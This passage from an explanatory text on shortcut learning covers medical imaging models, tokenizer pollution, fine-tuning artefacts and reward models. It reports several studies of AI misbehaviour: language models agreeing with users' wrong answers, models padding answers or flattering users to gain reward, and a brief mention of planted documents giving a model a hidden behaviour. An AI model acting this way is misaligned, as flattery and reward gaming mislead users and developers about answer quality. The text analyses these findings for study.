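*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of the ambiguity of an external test. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the resulting ultrasound to show blood and oxygen in the tissue. The study used calf images from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that can make walking painful. Each person's images came from one of two machines of the same model.

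The machines left different marks on the images, such as streaks from broken sensors and rings of noise. Bender and colleagues corrected these faults as well as they could, but a network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0. Even on a patch 3 mm square, about 1% of the image, its AUC was 0.98 with all the wavelengths of light and 0.74 with only one.

The researchers then trained networks to detect the disease, using training sets in which the machine and the disease were correlated to different degrees. They measured the correlation with φ, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. If each machine scans the same number of people and half of all the people are ill, φ is the share of ill people on one machine minus the share on the other. A φ of 0.5 then means that 75% of the people scanned on one machine are ill, compared with 25% on the other.

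A network trained on data with a correlation of |φ| = 0.5 did well when the test set had the same correlation or a stronger one, but its AUC declined steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. A network trained without the correlation had a stable AUC across all the tests. Every test drew on the same pool of people, disease and machines, so a harder group of patients is unlikely to explain the decline.

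The table shows the difference in each network's results between the two machines, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the network detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it identifies as healthy.

| Training set | Gap in specificity | Gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| φ of 0.5 in size | 50 (19 to 75) | 31 (0 to 62) |
| φ of 0 | 7 (−19 to 31) | 13 (−19 to 44) |

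The first network tended to classify people as ill if the first machine had scanned them and healthy if the second had. This bias was already evident at φ = 0.25, where 62.5% of the people scanned on one machine were ill, compared with 37.5% on the other. A study that recruits at two clinics could easily end up with such a split. The second network seems fair, but its intervals are too wide to exclude a considerable gap.

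Bender and colleagues suggest that the networks used the machine so readily because it was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUC was only about 0.77. This fits the theory of simplicity bias. In *SpurBreast*, the scanners differed in field strength, which matched the label perfectly. The photoacoustic study found a similar effect with a partial correlation and two machines that were different versions of the same model.

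Balancing the training set prevented most of the harm, even though the machine's marks remained in the images. A network can therefore recognise the machine without making wrong diagnoses. Using only one machine could still lead to wrong diagnoses, because its sensors wear out. If a clinic scans all its patients first and the healthy volunteers a year later, the machine's age will be correlated with the disease.

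### Matching people on their symptoms

Researchers can also remove a correlation from the test set by matching each infected person with an uninfected one who is similar in other recorded respects. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers designed to detect COVID-19 from recordings of coughs and other sounds. Accuracy fell when they matched infected and uninfected participants on measured confounders.

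A made-up example shows why. Suppose 800 of 1,000 infected participants have symptoms, but only 200 of 1,000 uninfected ones do. A classifier that can detect only whether someone has symptoms would have an AUC of (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2, or 0.80, by the same formula as for the hospitals. Matching on symptoms leaves 200 pairs with symptoms and 200 pairs without. The classifier's AUC is then 0.50, because symptoms are equally common in both groups.

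However, matching discards 1,200 of the 2,000 participants in the example. It also can't balance factors that nobody noted, such as the type of phone or the room where a participant made the recording, so any accuracy that remains may still come from a shortcut.

People can report their symptoms without a classifier, so a recording is worth making only if it adds to what they report. Matching on symptoms tests whether it does. This could seem too strict, because COVID-19 causes coughs and a classifier that responds to a cough is responding to a real effect of the disease. Coppock and colleagues found no evidence that the classifier did better than a simple symptom checker.

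### Stratified tests on tumour slides

Stratifying is similar to matching, but researchers divide the test set into groups that share a confounder and measure accuracy within each group, instead of pairing people. A University of Warwick press release from March 2026, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, describes a study of this kind by Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers.

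The models in the study use microscope images of tumours to predict biomarkers, which are molecular traits that help doctors choose a treatment. One of these is a mutation in BRAF, a gene involved in cell growth. Tumours with this mutation often also have microsatellite instability (MSI), in which faulty DNA repair lets errors build up in short repeated stretches of DNA. A model can therefore predict the BRAF mutation by recognising the appearance of MSI.

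Suppose a hypothetical collection has 200 tumours with MSI, of which 100 have a BRAF mutation, and 800 tumours without MSI, of which 40 have the mutation. The first model in the table detects only MSI. The second also detects a weak sign of the mutation itself, which it uses to rank tumours that have the same MSI status.

| AUC for the BRAF mutation | All tumours | Tumours with MSI | Tumours without MSI |
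|---|---|---|---|
| Model that detects only MSI | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model that also detects a weak sign of BRAF | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The two models have similar scores on the whole collection, but only the second is useful within a group. According to the release, accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested real models within groups such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers. The release does not include figures for these groups, and a fall to 0.65 would have different implications from a fall to 0.50. Some fall is expected from any model that uses MSI, even one that also recognises the mutation.

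The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, a score pathologists already give for how abnormal a tumour looks. For certain biomarkers, the models scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored about 75%. If guessing would score 50% on this measure, grade alone provides about five-sixths of the models' advantage over guessing. This comparison is useful for deciding whether a model is worth buying, but it doesn't prove that the models rely on grade, since a model could reach 80% using quite different features.

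### When the correlation is stable

MSI is a property of the tumour, not an artefact of slide collection. Whether its correlation with BRAF is spurious depends on where and how people use the model. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author of the Warwick study, compares such a model to someone who predicts rain by looking at umbrellas, though defenders of these models could reply that umbrellas are a good sign of rain.

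In the invented collection of 1,000 tumours, a laboratory that could test only 200 would find 100 of the 140 BRAF mutations by choosing the tumours with MSI, but only about 28 by choosing at random. The model is helpful for this purpose as long as MSI and BRAF mutations occur together about as often as they did in training. According to the University of Warwick release, such models can still be valuable for triage and research.

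The argument from stability fails when the model is used to choose a drug. If doctors gave a BRAF drug to every patient whose tumour had MSI, half of those 200 patients would get a drug aimed at a mutation they didn't have, and 40 patients with the mutation would not get it. The argument also fails if the laboratory already tests for MSI, because the model that detects only MSI would then add no information.

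*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, is more favourable. It concludes that together the studies support the idea that ordinary tumour slides contain molecular information that models can extract. This is compatible with the Warwick result, because MSI is molecular information too. To show that a model detects a particular biomarker, a study has to control for the others.

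### Ink beside a mole

Editing an image, or photographing the same thing with and without an artefact, keeps the patient and the disease the same. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how gentian violet, a purple ink surgeons use to mark skin, affected a neural network already sold in Europe as an approved medical device. They used three sets of images, each showing 130 moles and melanomas.

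Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, so the network wrongly flagged more harmless moles. This is probably because doctors mark the moles that worry them, so ink appeared more often with melanoma in the training images. But the network might also respond to purple ink because it resembles the dark pigment of some melanomas. To separate these explanations, one could train a second network without inked images and see whether ink still raised its scores.

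Higher melanoma scores should also make the network less likely to miss real melanomas, just as the watermark made cartons easier to recognise. Testing the network only on marked melanomas would therefore overstate how well it detects melanomas in general.

DeGrave and colleagues also edited images, swapping the left and right markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one. On the negative X-ray, the new marker raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85. This multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to raise a probability from 0.01% to 99%. On the positive X-ray, the swap divided the odds by about 280.

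As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did. Judging by the reported p-value, four random patches raised the negative X-ray's score more than the marker did, so other small parts of an image could also overturn the result. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray, where they usually appeared in the positive images, had a similar effect.

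### Diet from a knee

Hill and colleagues (2024) trained models that could "predict" people's diet from X-rays of their knees. A knee joint is unlikely to reveal what someone eats, so the models probably used indirect clues, such as the person's age or sex, or the hospital's equipment. The experiments with networks that recognised a hospital or a photoacoustic machine were more direct tests, because the researchers knew which clue they were looking for.

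The test works only if the target can't plausibly be predicted from the anatomy in the image. Diet, for example, could affect how a knee looks, because it affects body weight and weight affects knees. Even a clear success shows only that the images contain spurious clues and that a network can find them. Like the hypothesis-only test for text, it doesn't show that a network trained to diagnose arthritis uses the same clues.

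The table compares the four designs.

| Design | What stays the same | Another reason for the result | What a reassuring result can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| External test | The model | Different patients, disease or labels | Shortcuts that work in both places |
| Matching or stratifying | The model and the data source | The confounder is part of the disease | Confounders that nobody recorded |
| Altered input | The model and the patient | The edit itself resembles disease or disturbs the image | Artefacts that nobody thought to edit |
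| Implausible target | The images | The target has a real link to the image | Clues unrelated to that target |

An external test measures how much accuracy a model loses in practice but not why. DeGrave and colleagues' case is stronger than most because they also edited images, which can identify a cause. But editing images doesn't show how much of the loss that cause explains. To measure how much of the lost half came from the markers, they would have had to remove the markers from every X-ray, train new networks and repeat the external test.

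## Language models: artefacts in web text, fine-tuning sets and human ratings

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a smaller set of example answers. In the third stage, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer.

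Each stage of training can introduce artefacts. They are often harder to trace than the marks of a hospital's scanner, because the companies behind the most widely used models keep their training data secret. Researchers have to infer the cause from the model's behaviour or vocabulary.

### Spam in the vocabulary

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A long phrase therefore becomes a single token only if it is common in the sample.

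*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined GPT-4o's vocabulary, which OpenAI was still using for GPT-5 in August 2025. A panel of experts judged 773 (46.6%) of its roughly 1,660 Chinese tokens longer than two characters to be polluted, including 459 phrases from gambling and 219 from pornography. One polluted token is the phrase for "green grass", which is also the name of a pornographic app. The panel's broad definition also covers phrases such as "watch online", but gambling and pornography alone account for 41% of these long tokens. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted tokens.

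Anyone can read the vocabulary, so it is direct evidence that the text OpenAI used to build it contained a lot of spam. It is weaker evidence about the training text, because a company can build a vocabulary from one collection and train the model on another.

To find out whether the tokens affect the models, Zhang and colleagues asked several models to explain and repeat polluted and ordinary Chinese tokens.

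| Model | Explained, ordinary | Explained, polluted | Repeated, ordinary | Repeated, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (older vocabulary) | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4-turbo splits these phrases into several shorter tokens, and it repeated all of them. It was 14 points worse at explaining them than ordinary phrases, so part of GPT-4o's 44-point gap is probably because the phrases are obscure. But repeating a phrase doesn't require knowing what it means, so the failures in the last column suggest that the newer models had hardly learned to use these tokens.

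Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases were common in the pretraining text but rare in later training. When they gave a model one polluted phrase, it tended to output others, as one would expect if the phrases had mostly appeared together on spam pages in its training data. They illustrate this with a Chinese news site in mC4, a public collection of web text, where most of the text is normal but one gambling phrase appears 67 times, at the top and bottom. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it against GPT-4o's training data.

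They also estimated how much spam the data contained. Byte-pair encoding creates common tokens first, so a token's position i in the vocabulary gives a rough idea of its frequency F. They built vocabularies from public collections and fitted a curve with constants a and b:

$$F(i)=e^{a}\,i^{\,b}$$

Here b is negative, so later tokens are rarer. The method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted, while checking the tokens in the collection itself gave 2.14%, so the method is accurate enough to give the order of magnitude.

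Researchers estimated that pages related to a Japanese pornographic actress, whose name is a token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, made up about 0.5% of the model's training data. When they added such pages to a public collection at that rate and built a new vocabulary from it, the name appeared at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. This supports the estimate, but a different mixture of texts could put the name in the same place. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 0.5% refers to all the training data or only the Chinese part.

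Its claim that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a Chinese word for "hello" seems to be a mistake. The two tokens are only 1.4% apart in position, so their estimated frequencies should be similar. The method weights tokens by length when calculating shares of the text, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two. The name probably takes up 2.6 times as much text, mostly because it is longer.

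### Vegetative electron microscopy

Spam phrases become tokens because they are common, but a model can also learn an artefact that occurs on very few pages. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless but sounds like a laboratory technique. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two unrelated errors.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" first arose in the digitising of two papers from the 1950s, when the scanning process joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. It also appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real technique. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by one dot.

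By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". A Russian chemist had noticed it in a since-retracted paper, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Scientific fraud investigators treat such phrases as possible signs of a paper mill, a business that produces fake research papers.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them extracts from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all used the phrase.

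The completions are direct evidence that the models could reproduce the error. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and inferred that the most likely source of the error was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. But GPT-3 was also much larger than GPT-2, so it may simply have been better at memorising.

The test also doesn't show how often a model would write the phrase in a new paper, because the extracts came from papers that already contained it. Language models may have helped spread the phrase in the 2020s, but copying and further translation errors could have done so too.

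Researchers reported in 2025 that the number of planted documents needed to give a language model a hidden behaviour stayed nearly constant as models and their training sets grew. This may not hold for accidental errors. Planted documents are all designed to produce the same behaviour, but many correct pages may contradict an accidental error. For example, most pages about electron microscopy use the right name.

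### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than web collections, and their writers often reuse the same sentence patterns. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn to associate a sentence pattern with a topic. In its opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar sequence of parts of speech.

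For a controlled test, researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data, on 21,606 examples made from facts in Wikipedia. The model had to supply Y in neutrally worded sentences such as "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence structure, with no exceptions.

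They then changed the sentences in several ways. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2.

| Test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Same structure, words of opposite meaning | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Same structure, random words | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Same meaning, new structure | 53% | 75% | 84% |
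| Structure from a different kind of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Reversing the meaning had almost no effect on accuracy, but using the structure of another kind of fact cut it by 41 to 54 percentage points. Random words lowered accuracy even more, so the models did not rely on structure alone.

The fourth row helps to explain the drop in the fifth, because a new structure is unfamiliar to the model but not associated with the wrong kind of fact. The smallest model dropped 40 points on a new structure, so unfamiliarity could account for most of its 51-point drop on the wrong structure. The largest model dropped only 10 points on a new structure but 54 on the wrong one. The evidence that models associated structure with subject is therefore much stronger for the largest model.

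The neutral wording is also ambiguous. A musician has a birthplace, an occupation and a native language, and "has a fundamental association with" doesn't specify which one the model should give. The sentence structure may be the only clue, in which case it is sensible for the model to use it. The experiment shows that models can learn to use this clue from a fine-tuning set, but it probably exaggerates the effect on clearly worded questions.

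Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in FlanV2, a real fine-tuning collection that puts tasks into fixed templates. Its tasks include judging the sentiment of tweets and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They did not know which templates each model had seen with each example, so they counted a pairing as familiar if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording, and as unfamiliar if it answered incorrectly. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms and tested the model again.

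For tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on familiar pairings and 48% on unfamiliar ones. For pairs of sentences, it scored 61% and 46%. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36% for tweets, and 44% and 21% for sentence pairs. Llama-4-Maverick's scores hardly differed between familiar and unfamiliar pairings, at 33% on both for tweets, and 84% and 81% for sentence pairs.

These gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because sorting by correct answers produces a gap by itself. Suppose half of the templates are clear and give 80% accuracy, the other half are confusing and give 40%, and synonyms make no difference. Two-thirds of the pairings the model gets right have clear templates, so its accuracy on them in the second test is about 67%. Only a quarter of the pairings it gets wrong have clear templates, so its accuracy on those is 50%. The gap is 17 points even though the model has not associated any template with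 a subject.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because OLMo-2 is the only model they know was trained on these examples. They also did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

### Ambiance as a sign of praise

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* also tested whether further training would weaken models' learned association between "ambiance" and praise. The researchers fine-tuned models on 2,019 of the restaurant reviews selected so that "ambiance" predicted praise, then tested them on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. On average, the models' ratings followed the pattern in 40.3% of these reviews.

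The researchers then applied consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers. In one version, the model writes three answers to each prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it on the one it assigns the highest probability. This requires no human labels, but gives the model no new information about which answers are right. A model that treats "ambiance" as praise may do so every time, making its answers consistent but wrong.

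Across seven methods, about half of the runs (86 of 173) reduced the association. Five of the methods trained a model on its own answers, and their average effects on the rate ranged from −3.9 to +2.5 percentage points. The other two trained a model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. One lowered the rate by 13.2 points and the other raised it by 9.5, but neither effect was consistent enough to rule out chance.

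Larger models did better. Nine of ten runs on models with 70 billion parameters reduced the association, by 25.5 points on average. But these runs applied five methods to two fine-tuned models, so they are not ten independent tests. If the association happened to be easy to weaken in those two models, most of the methods could have worked for that reason.

### Users who are always right

The same study fine-tuned models on about 20 examples in which a user gave an answer to an arithmetic problem and the assistant confirmed it. Because the user was right every time, the models could fit the examples either by checking the arithmetic or by always agreeing.

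In tests where users were wrong, the models agreed with them 77.6% of the time on average. This figure excludes runs in which fine-tuning failed to produce the behaviour, so it overstates how reliably 20 examples can produce it. Some models may also have tended to agree with users before fine-tuning.

Consistency training usually made models agree with wrong answers more often, and it reduced this agreement in only 43 of 174 runs. The researchers suggest that agreeing is a stable tendency, so a model's own answers reinforce it. The increase occurred mostly in base models, which have had only pretraining. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised the rate of agreement with wrong answers by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but had almost no net effect in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

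### Three training methods compared

Developers can fine-tune a model in several ways, and some might be less likely than others to teach it a shortcut. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, a study from the company Scale AI, compared three:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a good answer
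- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one
- Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses answers marked individually as good or bad.

The study used nine training sets, each with a planted shortcut. In one, correct answers to questions about a passage contained an irrelevant date. In another, every correct answer to an arithmetic problem was between 1 and 5. Each set had two versions, with the shortcut affecting either 10% or 90% of the records. Training three sizes of Llama model on each version with three methods produced 162 models.

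No method was best in every case. Supervised fine-tuning often scored about 40–48% on questions about a passage when the shortcut was a word or a date, compared with 30–34% for DPO and KTO. DPO and KTO did better on arithmetic. Most combinations did badly on instructions such as writing a certain number of sentences. Raising the share of spurious records from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but sometimes made little difference or improved it.

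These results are more useful for choosing a method for a task than for judging which method resists shortcuts. DPO and KTO were already ahead on arithmetic when only 10% of the records were spurious, so they may suit arithmetic better. Supervised fine-tuning was more accurate on questions about a passage, but its accuracy on those questions dropped more sharply as the share of spurious records rose.

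The comparison also includes only training sets with a shortcut, so it can't show how much harm the first 10% did. That harm could be considerable, since Mulchandani and Kim found that eyeglasses on 10% of the male faces were enough to affect a network's predictions for women.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. It reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. The difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer one to the other, by the same formula that Chatbot Arena uses to rank models. Developers train the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. They then train the language model to write answers that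 get high scores.

A reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality even if raters don't care about length. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one, which is also the longer one in 700 pairs. A reward model that detects only length will fit these choices best by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(700/300), or 0.85, which the logistic function converts to a 70% probability that raters choose it. A better reward model would also detect accuracy, but length can still help it predict the choices if it detects accuracy imperfectly.

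The language model can then gain reward by padding its answers. Training itself breaks the correlation between length and accuracy, because the padded answers are longer but no more accurate. In the cow example, by contrast, the correlation fails because someone uses the model in a drier region. Shuieh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on preferences merely taught models to write longer answers.

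Lists can gain reward in the same way if the better answers in the comparisons happen to use more of them. Flattery can also gain reward. If users are right most of the time, answers that agree with them will usually be more accurate, so the reward model may learn to favour agreement. The 20 arithmetic examples are an extreme case of this, although they involved no reward model.

Raters may also favour these features directly. A rater with hundreds of answers to compare may pick the longer one because it looks thorough, just as an annotator might label reviews in capitals as "angry". But a rater who finds a list easier to read has a real preference. Whether it is a fault for the reward model to score lists higher depends on what the developer wants it to measure.

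To test whether a reward model responds to a feature itself, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in little else. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, creates such pairs by rewriting answers. One instruction is to write a vague version that mentions many aspects of the subject without much detail. Another is to write a more precise version of about the same length. If a reward model scores the vague version higher, length can't be the reason. The study uses similar instructions to replace jargon with plain language.

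Such rewrites are never perfect, because changing one feature can change others. For example, making an answer more precise may also make it more useful, so a reward model that prefers the precise version isn't necessarily biased, though a preference for the vague version would be harder to defend.

### Goblins

Companies can investigate their own models more directly, because they have the training data and reward signals. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

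OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as frequent per response with the personality as without it. OpenAI's instructions for the personality were to use playful language, which explains part of the difference.

The company then compared answers to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. Using the same problems removes differences in subject matter, but the answers with those words may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing only the word "goblin" and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself raised the score.

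The habit also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks this can get worse when developers reuse rewarded answers that mention goblins as fine-tuning examples, because the next model learns the habit directly from them. The company found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusual numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

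OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But the company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although GPT-5.5 never had the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

OpenAI's account is more direct than any outsiders could give of a closed model, but they can't check the data. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from human comparisons. The case therefore shows how a reward can spread an irrelevant habit, but not that human raters liked goblins.

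## Recurring patterns of error

If we know how often an artefact appears with each label, we can predict which cases a model that relies on it will get wrong.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A marker, such as a letter that one scanner prints, is on the X-rays of 90 ill patients and 90 healthy ones. A model that uses only the marker classifies those 180 patients as ill and the other 820 as healthy.

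| Group | Patients | Model's answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, marker | 90 | Ill | 0 |
| Ill, no marker | 10 | Healthy | 10 |
| Healthy, marker | 90 | Ill | 90 |
| Healthy, no marker | 810 | Healthy | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 100 |

The model identifies 90% of the ill patients and classifies 90% of all patients correctly. But it misses every ill patient without the marker and flags every healthy patient with it, so half of the 180 patients it flags are healthy. Labelling everyone healthy would also be right for 90% of patients.

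### False alarms and misses

False alarms occur when the spurious feature appears without its usual label. For example, Winkler and colleagues found that surgical ink raised a network's melanoma scores for harmless moles. False alarms can also occur because the feature resembles the disease, as purple ink might, or because the developer set the alarm threshold too low. If the threshold is too low, there would also be many false alarms among healthy patients without the feature.

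A model that relies on a spurious feature can miss ill patients who lack it. For example, a model that detects chest drains rather than collapsed lungs may overlook untreated patients. But untreated cases may also be milder and harder to see, which could explain some of these misses.

Ordinary test sets often contain few X-rays that show pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) without a chest drain, or a drain without pneumothorax. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) therefore tests models that detect pneumothorax on equal numbers of X-rays from all four combinations of disease and drain.

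### Hidden stratification

High average accuracy can hide failure in a subgroup that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a model can do well on the common kinds while missing a rare, aggressive one.

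A well-known example is a network trained to find pneumothorax in the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. He then labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
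| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The network therefore did worst on the untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal.

The gap doesn't prove that the network used the drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that small untreated collapses are so subtle that radiologists often miss them, which may exaggerate the difference. They also found subgroup failures with no obvious artefact. A hip-fracture model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

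Finding these groups is difficult if nobody knows what to look for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features. Drains were present in 17% of cases in a high-error cluster and 84% in a low-error one. The same method barely separated the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the records needed to define such groups may be incomplete or missing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns of failures caused by properties of the image signal that clinical records don't list.

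### Newer tests with chest drains

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, large pretrained models that developers adapt to particular tasks. The study's 4,758 X-rays are a real counterpart to the table of markers.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,753 | 626 |
| No pneumothorax | 266 | 2,113 |

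A rule that predicted a collapsed lung whenever a chest tube was present would be right 81% of the time, with an AUC of 0.81. When Li, Dapamede and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on each model's existing features, the AUCs ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. The tube alone could therefore account for more than four-fifths of the weakest model's advantage over guessing. After comparing small collapses with and without tubes, they concluded that the models use this shortcut.

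Tubes were slightly more common with the smallest quarter of lung collapses (77%) than with the largest (71%), perhaps because a tube lets the lung expand again. Tubes were thus most common in cases that are probably hard to recognise, where Mulchandani and Kim found that a planted line had the most effect.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) as finding that six models trained on images and text did better on X-rays with drains. Pedersen and colleagues tested one of these models, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap on the NIH images, where its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

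Part of the reason may be poor drain labels. For patients without pneumothorax, the labels came from a network trained to recognise drains only on patients with pneumothorax. It labelled 46% of the patients without pneumothorax as having drains, compared with 11% in the collection that Li, Dapamede and colleagues used. Pedersen and colleagues also inspected five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Such errors mix patients with and without drains, which can hide a difference between the two groups.

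The size of the gap also depends on which healthy patients are used for comparison. Comparing each group of ill patients with all 900 healthy ones gives the marker-only model an AUC of 0.95 for ill patients with the marker and 0.45 for those without. Comparing each group only with healthy patients who have the same marker status gives an AUC of 0.50 for both, so the gap disappears. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have made the second kind of comparison, so their small gap doesn't show that MedCLIP ignores drains. But AUCs above 0.8 within both groups suggest that it detects more than the drain.

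Models can avoid relying on drains. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial model trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did not do significantly worse on cases without a drain. However, there were only 65 such cases, the test X-rays came from the same population as the training data, and Seah's contact address was at the company that sells the model.

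### A fall when the source changes

A model's accuracy can fall at a hospital that uses the marker differently. If the hospital prints the marker on every X-ray, the marker-only model's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. If the hospital never prints the marker, the model misses all 100 ill patients but its accuracy stays at 90%, so overall accuracy alone doesn't reveal the failure.

The COVID-19 networks' fall on X-rays from a new source is a real example, though different patients or labels can have the same effect. If someone has identified the marker, a simple calculation helps to separate these causes:

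$$\text{expected accuracy}=\sum_g \text{new share of group } g\times\text{old accuracy in group } g$$

Suppose half of the ill and half of the healthy patients at the new hospital have the marker. The expected accuracy is then 50%. If the actual accuracy is close to that, the different mix of groups is enough to explain the fall. If it is much lower, something else has changed too, such as the severity of the disease.

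### Models that score alike but behave differently

Two models can score the same on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can produce many models with equally good test scores and has no way to choose the right one. The coffee forecast with both a month and a promotion flag was underspecified.

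A simple epidemic model shows how large the consequences can be. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data reveal only that difference. The largest share of the population infected at once depends on the product R = βD:

$$\text{peak share infected}=1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R}$$

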